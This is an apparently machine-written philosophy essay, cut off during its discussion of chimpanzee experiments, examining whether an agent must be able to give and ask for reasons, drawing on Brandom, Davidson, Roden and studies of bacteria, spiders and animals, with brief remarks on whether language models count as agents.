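# Whether an agent must be able to give and ask for reasons, and what the answer means for judging artificial agents

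## The question, its terms and where it comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and of agency as the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers disagree about what else a being needs to count as an agent. On one influential view, it must take part in a social practice in which it makes claims, gives reasons for them, asks others for theirs, and judges its own conduct by standards it shares with them. The philosopher David Roden rejects that view in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, a 2017 chapter. He holds that nobody has any warrant for claiming that every agent, or every serious intelligence, must be a "subject of discourse", able to measure what it does against public standards. If he is right, philosophers cannot work out in advance what every possible agent must be like, including machines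 that nobody has built.

Roden traces the view he attacks from Immanuel Kant to two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who tie genuine thought and autonomy to the ability to follow public rules of inference. He takes most seriously the version in Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), which Brandom offers as an account of what a community must do for its words and thoughts to have any content of their own. Roden draws out a consequence for the future because his subject is posthumans, nonhuman descendants of present-day humans that arise through some technological change. He uses "descendant" broadly enough to include an uploaded mind, a synthetic organism or an artificial intelligence.

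### The bounded and the unbounded view

Roden sets out his opponents' position, which he calls anthropologically bounded posthumanism, as a numbered argument. In slightly plainer words than his, it runs:

1. Every agent satisfies certain constraints on thought and agency.
2. Whoever knows itself to be an agent can correctly infer that every other agent satisfies these constraints as well.
3. Human agents know that they are agents.
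4. So human agents can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the constraints.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.

Human agents can therefore correctly infer that posthuman agents would satisfy the constraints too.

The argument leaves the constraints unspecified. One candidate is discursive normative competence, the ability to take part in discourse and to measure one's own performance, and that of others, against public standards. The discourse requirement holds that nothing is an agent unless it has this competence. Roden's example of a similar view is Daryl Wennemann's *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), which adopts the Kantian idea that agency consists in the capacity to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms. On this view, future agents might be robots with strange bodies and habits, but they would still be social beings and, arguably, speakers of a language.

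The argument depends most on premise 2, which supposes that an agent can discover what agency requires of every agent by reflecting on its own agency. Premise 1 is more modest. There may well be constraints, perhaps physical ones, that every agent meets but that no agent could discover from its own case. Premises 1 and 5 already entail that posthumans would meet whatever constraints there are. Premise 2 adds that humans can know which constraints those are before seeing a posthuman. A single clear case of an agent that failed to meet a constraint identified through reflection would show that reflection is a poor guide here.

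Arguments of this kind are called transcendental arguments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains, they start from something nobody doubts, such as the fact that people have experiences or make judgements, and claim that something else must also be true because the first thing would be impossible without it. Barry Stroud objected that the mere belief that this condition holds can always take the place of the condition itself, so the argument shows how people must think but leaves open how things are. Schüz (2023) disputes the consensus that this objection defeats every such argument about the world, so it would be rash to dismiss premise 2 on Stroud's authority alone. Still, it is natural to worry that beings who talk may be unable to picture agents as anything but beings who talk.

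Roden opposes the bounded view with an unbounded one, which leaves it to experience or engineering to settle what posthuman agents are like. They might be social and exchange reasons much as people do, or they might differ from people in ways nobody can imagine without making or becoming one. The unbounded view therefore claims only that reflection on human practice cannot rule out agents without language, not that future agents will lack it.

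### The vocabulary of the dispute

A norm is a standard by which a performance is correct or incorrect, whereas a regularity is only what usually happens. If most pupils in a class write "seperate", that spelling is regular in the class but still a mistake. Much of the debate about Brandom concerns how such a standard comes to apply when all anyone can observe is what people do and how others react.

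Discourse is the social practice of making claims, challenging them, and giving and asking for reasons. For example, one friend says that the last train has gone, another asks how she knows, and she replies that she looked at the timetable. Brandom (2018) defines the kind of content that sentences have as whatever can "both serve as and stand in need of reasons". The claim about the train needed a reason, and it can now serve as a reason for calling a taxi.

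Her claim also changes her standing with her friends. In Brandom's theory, a claim binds the speaker to further things, called commitments, and the speaker's right to make the claim is called an entitlement. Her claim commits her to others, such as that waiting on the platform is pointless, and she loses her entitlement to it if she turns out to have read last year's timetable. People in a conversation have to keep track of their own and each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Roden illustrates this with a passer-by who sees a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper. She is entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing the building, but not to infer that Peter Parker is climbing it unless she has learned that he is Spiderman. A listener who already knows this has to keep her score separate from his own.

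Philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought that the milk has run out seems to be about milk without anyone's help, and this is called original intentionality. Brandom reserves the original kind for beings that can assess reasons. On his view, the state of a frog snapping at a fly has only derived intentionality, like the list, because observers supply its content. His argument for this view, and a related one from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, would make language a condition of having beliefs.

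The last term is opacity, which means that having an experience or a practice gives little knowledge of its nature. Someone choosing paint can see that two whites differ when the cards are side by side, but an hour later she cannot tell which one she is looking at. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) compares very fine differences of colour to the flow of time, which seems continuous although nobody's attention is fine enough to check that it is. He calls such phenomena "dark", and he distrusts premise 2 because he thinks that the human practices of interpreting and assessing one another are dark too.

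### Three questions under one word

In the loosest sense, anything that has an effect is an agent, including acid acting on metal. Philosophers have usually meant something far narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for much of the twentieth century they followed Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intentional action and tied intentional action to acting for a reason. Elisabeth Pacherie points out that this starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. There are many possible kinds of agency between that of acid and that of a person weighing reasons, and the meaning of the discourse requirement depends on which kind one has in mind.

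A minimal agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of ends of its own, whether or not it has language. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in a 2009 account summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count even bacteria as minimal agents, because they regulate their exchanges with the environment to stay alive. Roden uses a similar notion, that of a self-maintaining system that can exploit the world to survive. Accounts differ on how much "ends of its own" requires. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason to deny some claim to agency to a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room and checks the dust. They think of agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, and only the more sophisticated profiles include self-regulation by norms. Barandiaran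 and colleagues require a metabolism, which rules out the vacuum cleaner and every other existing machine.

An intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires with definite content. An accountable agent is one that others can properly ask to justify what it did, and can hold to its answer. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium in May 2026 where the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished similar levels of agency. His highest level is rational agency, the capacity to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons. Accountability is slightly different, because it concerns what other people may demand. At the same meeting, Alexis Morin-Martel said that ordinary social life depends on treating others as answerable, as people who can explain themselves and apologise.

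We can ask whether a system needs discourse to be a minimal agent, an intentional agent or an accountable agent, and these three questions can have different answers. Suppose a woman leaves her balcony door open, and her cat stalks and kills the neighbour's canary. The neighbour can ask the woman why she left the door open. She can say that the latch was broken, and he can reply that she has known about it for a month. He can't have this exchange with the cat. Being held to an answer takes some grasp of what an answer is, so there is a good case that accountable agency needs discourse. But the cat still acted, even though the neighbour can't ask it for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of action that a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire does not. One can therefore hold, without contradiction, that accountable agents need discourse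 and minimal agents do not.

The hard question is whether the cat believed that there was a canary on the balcony, or whether we only talk as if it did. Davidson and Brandom would say it had no such belief, because it has no language. In *Brandom and the brutes*, Nicholas Griffin replies that Brandom restricts intentionality to language users despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and against the natural tendencies of his own theory.

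Separating these questions resolves some of the disagreement between Roden and Brandom. Brandom's theory is about content, so it applies most directly to intentional agents, while Roden often has minimal agents in mind when he argues for liberal standards. A person could accept everything Brandom wrote about assertion and still agree with Roden that a self-maintaining machine with no language would be an agent of some kind. The two still disagree, however, because Roden also thinks that Brandom's account fails on its own terms. In his view, it cannot explain where norms come from without assuming the mental powers that it set out to explain.

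The different senses of "agent" are also confused in the other direction. A reviewer of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wanted him to say more about the difference between agency and moral agency, and remarked that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents. The complaint is fair, because calling something an agent in the minimal sense does not settle whether anyone may blame it, trust its word or sue it.

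### How a case can test the requirement

The discourse requirement has the same form as the claim that nothing is a bird unless it can fly. No number of sparrows can prove that claim, but a single penguin refutes it. Bats are irrelevant because they show only that something can fly without being a bird, which is consistent with the claim.

A counterexample to the discourse requirement would be a clear agent without discursive normative competence. Animals are the obvious candidates. Roden notes in passing that if participation in linguistic or cultural practices constitutes agency, almost any nonhuman animal agency becomes a contradiction in terms. Defenders of the requirement have to accept that result or apply the requirement only to intentional or accountable agents, not minimal ones.

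Language models may be able to give and ask for reasons without being agents. *Artificial Persons* (2026) credits the leading models with considerable normative competence: they can pick out the morally relevant features of a new case and work them into a reasoned judgement, more consistently across changes of wording than typical human subjects. Anandi Hattiangadi, who spoke at the symposium that Facal reports, holds that these models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are not agents in any meaningful sense. If both are right, it is false that anything with the competence is an agent, but it could still be true that every agent must have it. Other writers doubt that the models have even the competence. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Brandom's theory to them, treats their outputs as candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons. Humans decide the standing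 of those moves and do all the scorekeeping. On that reading, language models neither support nor count against the requirement unless there is some independent ground for calling them agents.

One can also withhold belief from a claim without refuting it. A naturalist who has watched the birds in only one garden has no warrant for saying that all birds fly, and would have none even if it were true. He can see this without finding a counterexample. The 2017 chapter makes a criticism that stops short of refutation, namely that the arguments for the requirement fail and human practices are too opaque for reflection to supply better ones. A year later Roden went further and wrote that bounded posthumanism is false if there could be an agent that can remake its own structure as finely as it likes. He concedes that such an agent may not be possible in worlds like ours, and he calls the example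 "salutary not demonstrative". To show that bounded posthumanism is false, the example must be really possible and really an agent.

Someone who defends a requirement for agency can dismiss any counterexample by saying that it is not an agent. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) applies a related requirement this strictly. It holds that an agent must be able to treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that language models trained on human ratings of their answers cannot do this, because the training reduces every value to a single score to maximise. Any system without this capacity, however sophisticated, is then an instrument rather than a deficient agent. This differs from the discourse requirement because it does not mention conversation, but it raises the same difficulty about evidence. Sarma claims to derive the conditions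 from the limits of physical computation, and that derivation would have to hold up on its own. Without it, the requirement becomes a decision about how to use the word "agent". No case could then refute the requirement, and it would predict nothing about a system's behaviour. A machine could pursue its ends, resist interference and rearrange its surroundings for years and still not count as an agent.

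## A parrot that says "red" and the argument that agency needs discourse

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A small child learning her colours says the same words on the same occasions. A listener could not tell the two apart from the words alone, yet most people would say that the child has told them something and the parrot has not. According to Wanderer, in *Parrots*, Brandom has several times introduced his account of mind and language by asking what the difference is. Brandom's answer leads to the most developed argument for the discourse requirement. The argument begins with meaning and needs further steps to support a conclusion about agency.

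### What the child has that the parrot lacks

The parrot and the child both reliably respond to red things in one way and to other things in another. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, calls this a reliable differential responsive disposition, and he points out how little it takes to have one. Iron has one, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so do thermostats and land mines. Nobody thinks a rusting gate has a belief about the damp, so the disposition alone cannot make the child's words a report.

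The child also knows how her claim relates to other claims. She knows that if the tomato is red, it is coloured and not green. If somebody tells her it is scarlet, she has a reason to call it red. If her brother says it is green, she can disagree and take it to the window to show him. The parrot makes no such connections. People can draw conclusions from its squawk, as they can from a gauge, but the parrot can't. Following Sellars, Brandom concludes that only the child applies the concept red, because having a concept means knowing, in practice, what follows from applying it, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out.

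He calls the child sapient and the parrot merely sentient. A sentient creature tells things apart and responds to them, often very well, while a sapient one can also assess reasons and answer to them. His view implies that nobody could have a language made up only of reports. A child whose whole vocabulary was "That's red" would be in the parrot's position, however accurate she was, because nothing would follow from what she said. She has to learn several connected words before any of them expresses a concept.

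A story that Brandom takes from Sellars shows how a claim differs from a mere response. John works in a tie shop and names colours reliably in daylight. Then the shop gets electric lights, under which some blue ties make him want to say "green". He discovers the problem by taking ties outside and checking their colours with other people. From then on, when he feels the same urge under the lights, he says only that the tie looks green. He still has the old response, but he no longer endorses the claim that used to go with it. The parrot can't withhold a claim in this way because its "red" is only a response.

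According to this answer, the child differs from the parrot in what she can do, not in a private feeling of understanding, so a parrot that could do the same would be sapient too. But it is not obvious how many inferences a speaker must master to count as sapient. A parrot trained to squawk "coloured" after "red" and to screech at the word "green" would hardly be a reasoner, yet the child also learns her inferences a few at a time. The same difficulty comes up with language models, which produce the sentences that follow from a claim as fluently as the claim itself.

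Carl Sachs, whose 2014 book is the subject of Syndicate's *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles*, objects to the comparison with iron. He imagines iron bars that have inexplicably acquired reason. They rust in the presence of oxygen and can make claims about it, so they would meet Brandom's conditions for observing oxygen, although they perceive nothing and pursue nothing. Sachs concludes that Brandom has left out a bodily kind of intentionality, shown in perceiving and moving, that animals have and iron lacks. His respondent Ramirez defends Brandom by arguing that an observer has to face the right way, keep her eyes open and stay sober, and that no iron bar could have these bodily skills. Sachs accepts that Brandom's theory has room for such skills, but still asks why an animal's skilled responses to its surroundings should not already count as intentional. Ramirez's defence doesn't settle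 that question, because it shows only that observers need bodily skills as well as language.

### Keeping score

In Brandom's theory, the child's skill is scorekeeping, which means keeping track of commitments and entitlements. Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, explains that a speaker committed to a claim must make it if someone properly prompts her, and must respond to proper challenges. Anyone who calls a tomato red is committed to calling it coloured and cannot be entitled to call it green. Lacking an entitlement is different from being barred from having it. Somebody who hasn't counted the jelly beans in a jar is not entitled to say that their number is odd, but she can become entitled by counting them. If she has already committed herself to the number being even, she is barred from calling it odd until she withdraws that commitment.

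The example of the passer-by who sees Spiderman on the skyscraper shows how a score changes. Suppose she saw Peter Parker go into his flat an hour ago, and is now with a friend who knows that Parker is Spiderman.

| What happens | How she scores herself | How her friend scores her |
|---|---|---|
| She says that Spiderman is climbing the building. | She is committed to this, and entitled to it because she can see him. She is not entitled to say that Parker is climbing. | The friend agrees about what she is entitled to say. He also thinks that her claim commits her to Parker's being up there, whether she knows it or not. |
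| She adds that Peter Parker is at home. | She has made two claims and sees no conflict between them. | The two claims are incompatible, so she cannot be entitled to both. |
| The friend tells her who Spiderman is, and she believes him. | She is now entitled to say that Parker is climbing, and committed to it. She has to withdraw the claim that he is at home. | Their scores agree again. |

The scene on the building is the same in the second and third rows. Roden explains that the example shows no community permanently fixes the inferential role of a name like "Spiderman", because what follows from a sentence depends on what else the speaker believes. On Brandom's view, understanding a speaker is keeping track of what follows from her words, given her beliefs and given one's own.

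Simonelli worries that this picture describes a mind entirely from the position of someone keeping score on it. He thinks critics such as the philosopher John McDowell object because it leaves out thinking as the thinker does it. When the passer-by learns who Spiderman is, her friend attributes a new commitment to her, but she also finds that she cannot help concluding that Parker is on the building. Simonelli proposes that the commitments a scorekeeper attributes to her correspond to what she is rationally compelled to judge, and the entitlements to what she is able to judge. If so, a defender of the discourse requirement must also show that no creature could be compelled or able to judge in this way without taking part in public scorekeeping.

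### The regress argument against Dennett

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a simpler view, which would allow the parrot some modest beliefs. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its nature and surroundings, and predict that it will act accordingly. If such predictions succeed on a large scale, the thing is an intentional system, and Dennett thinks that having real beliefs is nothing more than being such a system. A robot that runs mazes and a frog that catches flies both qualify, even though they can't talk.

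Brandom agrees with Dennett that we attribute beliefs to make sense of conduct, but he thinks this explains only half of what needs explaining. Roden sets out the argument from *Making It Explicit*. Interpreting a frog is itself an intentional act, because the interpreter has thoughts about the frog. If the frog's intentionality derives from the interpreter's, hers might derive from a second interpreter's, and so on. But if every interpreter's intentionality derived from someone else's, there would be none for the frog to derive. So some intentionality must be original, and a theory of intentionality has to explain what it takes to be an interpreter.

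The argument assumes that the frog's intentionality derives from an interpreter's, which Dennett need not accept. On his theory, the frog has beliefs if the intentional stance would predict its behaviour well, and that can be true of a frog in a pond nobody has ever visited. The interpreter's beliefs are then of the same kind as the frog's, so there is no regress. Brandom can reasonably reply that "would predict well" means "would allow some interpreter to predict well", so Dennett still hasn't explained what an interpreter is. But that would leave Dennett's explanation incomplete without bringing back the regress.

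Even a successful regress argument would show only that somebody has original intentionality. To show that original intentionality requires language, Brandom must also claim that an interpreter has to be able to judge whether thoughts and actions are reasonable, and that only participants in discourse can do this. He uses scorekeeping to explain how a community makes these judgments, but critics doubt that a practice can set standards unless the people in it already have thoughts.

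### From saying something to doing something

In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom (1998) extends the argument from claims to action by treating an intention as a second kind of commitment. To believe that it is raining is to acknowledge a commitment to its being so, and to intend to open an umbrella is to acknowledge a commitment to doing it. Action reverses the causal order of perception. A red tomato causes an observer to acknowledge a commitment, whereas acknowledging a commitment to open the umbrella causes a person to open it. Unlike a promise, her intention is owed to nobody, and she can change her mind without penalty. While the intention lasts, however, it rules out conflicting plans, such as keeping the umbrella shut.

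Practical reasoning leads from beliefs to intentions. A woman sees that only her umbrella will keep her dry, so she decides to open it. A bank clerk is going to work, so he puts on a necktie. Someone realises that repeating a piece of gossip would do pointless harm, so he keeps it to himself. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume would say that the first example leaves out a premise, that the woman wants to stay dry. Brandom thinks the reasoning is good without that premise, although a contrary wish, such as a wish to sing and dance in the rain, would spoil it. He compares it to the inference that a dry match will light if struck. A strong electromagnetic field would spoil that inference, but the inference doesn't need a premise ruling one out.

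On this account, to say that the woman wants to stay dry is to endorse a pattern of inferences on her behalf, including those that would lead her to stand under an awning or stay in the car if that were the only way to keep dry. Her desire is not a raw push that starts her reasoning. The necktie inference holds for anyone who works at the bank, whatever they want, and the one about gossip holds for everyone. A creature that draws no inferences would therefore have neither beliefs nor desires in Brandom's full sense. A follower of Hume can object that hunger moved animals long before anyone reasoned about food.

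Brandom's account leaves room for people to act without thinking, as they often do, because it distinguishes acting intentionally, acting with reasons and acting for reasons. The clerk acts intentionally if he acknowledges a commitment to wearing the tie, either beforehand or in putting it on. He acts with reasons if he is entitled to that commitment, so that he could defend it by mentioning the bank, even if he never thought of the bank. He acts for reasons only if proper reasoning led him to put the tie on. People can therefore act intentionally on a whim, but they must be the sort of creature whose commitments could have come from reasoning.

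Brandom ties action to discourse because he takes reasons for action to be claims. He adds that nobody can intend to put a ball through a hoop without knowing what would have to be true for the attempt to succeed. He thinks we can explain claims first and then action, but not the reverse, though he gives little argument for this in this paper. An opponent could start from an animal that goes after what it needs and treat claims as a late refinement. Brandom's definition gives a good account of intentional action among people who can justify themselves. The cat that pounces on the canary does not act in that sense, but it may still act in the sense that minimal agency requires.

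### Davidson's dog

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about belief without relying on scorekeeping. In "Rational Animals", he discusses a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak and paws at the trunk. Malcolm finds it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but Davidson denies that the dog has any such belief.

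Part of his case is that nobody can say exactly what the thought would be. The dog may think that the cat went up the oak, or only that it went up that tree. In "Thought and Talk", an earlier paper that Roden quotes, Davidson considers a dog that knows its master is home. The master is also Mr Smith and the president of the bank. We could ask a person whether they know that the president of the bank is home, but there seems to be no way to settle this for the dog.

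In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies replies that the argument is fallacious. If thoughts and sentences both have definite content, it does not follow that thoughts need sentences, unless only language can have definite content. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. Even if thoughts did have to resemble sentences, a creature that never speaks might have those sentences in an inner code, like the one the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed.

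The main argument is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. Roskies reconstructs several versions of it. Joined together, they run:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief understands that what it believes may be false.
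4. A creature that understands this has language.

So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

Premise 1 is plausible, and Roskies does not challenge it. It would be strange for the dog to hope that the cat was up the oak if the dog had no beliefs. Premise 3 is also hard to deny, since someone who thought beliefs could never be false would not understand what a belief is. The dispute is about premises 2 and 4.

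### Being wrong and knowing what it is to be wrong

Davidson defends premise 2 by arguing that to believe something is to hold it true, which nobody can do without some grasp of truth and error. He uses surprise as an example. If he believes he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised, and he thinks this surprise involves noticing a contrast between what he used to believe and what he believes now.

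It seems, though, that a creature can be wrong without knowing what it is to be wrong. Some orchids look and smell so much like female wasps that male wasps try to mate with them. The wasp has made a mistake, but we need not suppose that it has any idea of a mistake. A creature can even correct a mistake without having that idea. If the dog catches the cat's scent from the maple, it will leave the oak and run to the right tree. To do that, it has to register where the cat is now, but it doesn't have to think that it was wrong a moment ago. Roskies adds that a creature must be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them, which makes it odd to say that it needs beliefs about its beliefs in order to have any.

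A follower of Davidson can answer that a useful change of course need not involve correcting a belief. In "Rational Animals" Davidson mentions a heat-seeking missile. An onlooker might have no better way to predict its path than to say that it wants to destroy an aircraft and believes that turning left will help, but hardly anyone supposes that the missile really believes this. Something must distinguish the dog from the missile, and Davidson's candidate is a grasp of error. This is a good challenge, but there are other candidates. Sachs, in his reply to Ramirez in Syndicate, draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that an animal thinks when it solves a problem by imagining the results of different actions before trying any. That standard excludes a simple missile without requiring a concept of belief. Experiments would have to determine whether dogs meet it.

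Premise 4 depends on what the concept of belief involves, and Roskies shows that each reading creates a problem for the argument. The most demanding reading requires a creature to recognise that somebody else has a false belief, which most developmental psychologists have thought children can do only from about four. But a child of two or three can say that she thinks the ball is under the bed, and nobody doubts that she believes it, so premise 2 is false on this reading. The most modest reading requires only a sense that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. This makes premise 2 easier to accept but undermines premise 4, because infants and monkeys, who have no language, seem to show surprise at unexpected events. A third reading requires a creature to credit others with beliefs that explain what they do. Roskies admits that the evidence is least settled here, but says that Davidson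 gives no positive argument that this ability needs language. She suspects that the argument persuades people because they accept premise 2 on a modest reading and the step to language on a demanding one.

Davidson could insist that an infant who stares at an unexpected result is merely startled, and that real surprise includes the thought that one was mistaken. But he offered surprise as evidence, independent of speech, that a creature has the concept of belief. If only speech can show that the surprise is real, it no longer helps his case.

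He also has a more general reason for premise 4, which he calls triangulation. Two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and through this exchange they come to think of the object as existing apart from either one's view of it. Roskies doesn't see why the exchange has to be in words, since pointing or acting together might do as well. She also notes that a creature can't learn from a partner that there is an outside world unless it already takes the partner to be part of that world.

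Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that Malcolm's dog has no beliefs, desires or intentions, not that it did nothing when it ran to the oak. To conclude that it did nothing, Davidson also needs his theory of action, on which a performance is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Someone could accept his argument about language but reject this theory because the dog plainly ran to the oak to get at the cat. A defender will say that "to get at the cat" already credits the dog with a desire. But a minimal agent only needs an end that its behaviour serves, and we can identify that end by watching what the dog does, without deciding whether it was after a cat or the neighbour's cat.

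### Korsgaard and Wennemann

Some followers of Kant also make reasons central to agency, but not because they think language gives thoughts their content. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from reflection, arguing that a person who feels an impulse can step back from it and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she allows that other animals act too, guided by their instincts, although they cannot choose the principles they act on. On her view, the capacity to reflect therefore separates autonomous action from other action.

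Wennemann's condition, the capacity to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms, is more social. Roden reports that for Wennemann a person must be able to reflect on himself and his world as someone who shares in a community. This condition is closer to accountability than to Brandom's theory of content. A dog might have definite beliefs about the cat and still be unable to justify chasing it. The dog acts on Korsgaard's view, though not autonomously, but it is not an agent on Wennemann's.

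## Animals and infants that act without language

Few creatures are clearly agents and also clearly unable to give and ask for reasons. A bacterium clearly can't, but many people would hesitate to call it an agent. A chimpanzee or a two-year-old child is plainly an agent of some sort, but each has some of the abilities used in giving and asking for reasons, and the child is already learning to talk. If we start with the bacterium and move on to more complex creatures, we can see which of those abilities appear without the others.

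### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. It swims in a straight line for a moment, tumbles, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so on the whole it travels towards the sugar. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009), the cell has no notion of its own position. It can register only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling.

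There is some reason to call the cell's movement an action. The cell moves under its own power and in a way that feeds it, unlike a speck of dust drifting in the same dish. Three definitions of agency are attempts to explain this difference without mentioning language.

In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), the philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a creature acts when the whole creature behaves in a coordinated way that serves its needs, and the behaviour comes from its central capacities and not just from one of its parts. Walking to the kitchen is therefore something a person does, while digestion is only something her stomach does. Burge says that creatures that act are subject to "natural norms", standards that follow from what a capacity is for. A hawk that keeps missing mice is hunting badly, even if neither the hawk nor anyone else has an opinion about it.

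The bacterium seems to meet this definition, since the whole cell swims and its flagella have to turn together to move it forward. But it is doubtful that the word "central" applies, because a cell has no brain, and a critic could say that a few receptors and motors produce the swimming while the rest of the cell is just carried along. Unless there is some way to tell when the whole cell does something and when only its parts do, no observation could count against calling it a primitive agent.

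Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency, based on how a system is organised. First, an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. The lamp, pen and computer on a desk don't meet this condition, because they make up a workplace only when somebody treats them as one. Second, an agent must be the active source of what it does, which they call interactional asymmetry. Third, it must regulate what it does by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail, as a cell can fail to find food. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

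Asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that the agent is whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. They also doubt that statistics could pick out the agent, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way except for a split second at the edge. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment, their account comes to this:

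- dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q
- Δp = H(S), for a period T, where p stands for some of the conditions in Q

In the equations for S and E, the agent and the environment each change in ways that depend on both, which is also true of a stone in a river. Only the equation for p is asymmetric, because in it the agent's own state alters some of the conditions for a time, as when the diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air. The dive is still her action, even though gravity then pulls her down.

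Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, only the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the process doesn't depend on how the cell is organised | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
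| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the movements serve no goal of hers | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother does the warming | Yes, the kitten needs the warmth | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes, the swimming helps to keep it alive | Yes |

The last column is about a single interaction, so the same kitten can be an agent when it crawls back to its mother.

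The bacterium's norm exists because the bacterium will die if it stops feeding and repairing itself. Suppose a chemist adds a substance that triggers the cell's sugar receptors but can't nourish it. The cell swims towards the substance and starves. Something has gone wrong for the cell, regardless of what the chemist wanted.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the account does not require a metabolism. Other self-sustaining processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, might play the same role. The account does exclude a part that regulates by a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the system, which is why their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. A cell that swam toward sugar in the same way whether it was starving or full would be a weaker case.

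Roden has the loosest definition of an agent. He requires only that a self-maintaining system have some functional autonomy, which is the capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees, so arthritis reduces a person's and getting fit increases it. Roden needs this condition because he thinks of posthumans as products of technology that have stopped serving human purposes, and without it a discarded mobile phone would count as posthuman. A bacterium has a little functional autonomy. It lives on the sugar it finds, may be useful to the animal whose gut it inhabits, and would be worse off without its flagella.

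Some biologists argue that calling a bacterium an agent adds no testable prediction, because natural selection already explains why it swims towards food. They may be right that agency doesn't explain the swimming, but the word could still describe it correctly. Fermín Fulda, in *Natural Agency* (2017), argues that bacteria puzzle people who assume that agency requires cognition, because they then have to choose between calling bacteria mere automata and crediting them with full-blown minds. Fulda thinks bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines, although they lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that thinking agents have. If he is right, bacteria alone are enough to refute the discourse requirement, though the case against it doesn't depend on them.

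### A spider on the hunt

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. The legs may move in the same pattern, but only the walking spider is doing something. We can see this without asking whether the spider could justify its walk, which suggests that our ordinary idea of action doesn't require the ability to give reasons.

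Some spiders also seem to choose between routes. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* eat other spiders and often take a detour to reach them. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson reported in 1997 that these spiders looked over two routes from a perch, climbed down until the prey was out of sight, and still tended to take the route that led to it.

Susan Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals can have reasons of their own without having concepts of them. Such an animal doesn't respond to what it perceives in a fixed way, because its actions also depend on its goals. If one way of getting something fails, it can try another. A critic will say that a reason the animal can't conceive of is only our reason for describing it as we do. Hurley replies that the animal's perceptions and intentions together make some actions appropriate from its own perspective. Her reply is convincing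 to the extent that the animal switches means when one fails, and further experiments are needed to show how flexible a spider's hunting is in this way. The spider is therefore a good example of a minimal agent, but it is disputable whether it is also an intentional one.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Chimpanzees come closer to assessing reasons in Brandom's sense. ScienceAlert describes five experiments that Hanna Schleihauf, a psychologist at Utrecht University, and her colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. At a sanctuary in Uganda, they hid a piece of apple in a box, gave a chimpanzee a clue, let it choose a box, then gave it another clue and a second choice. Seeing the apple through a clear panel was strong evidence, while a rattle or a few crumbs were weak evidence. Each experiment involved 15 to 23 animals, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*.

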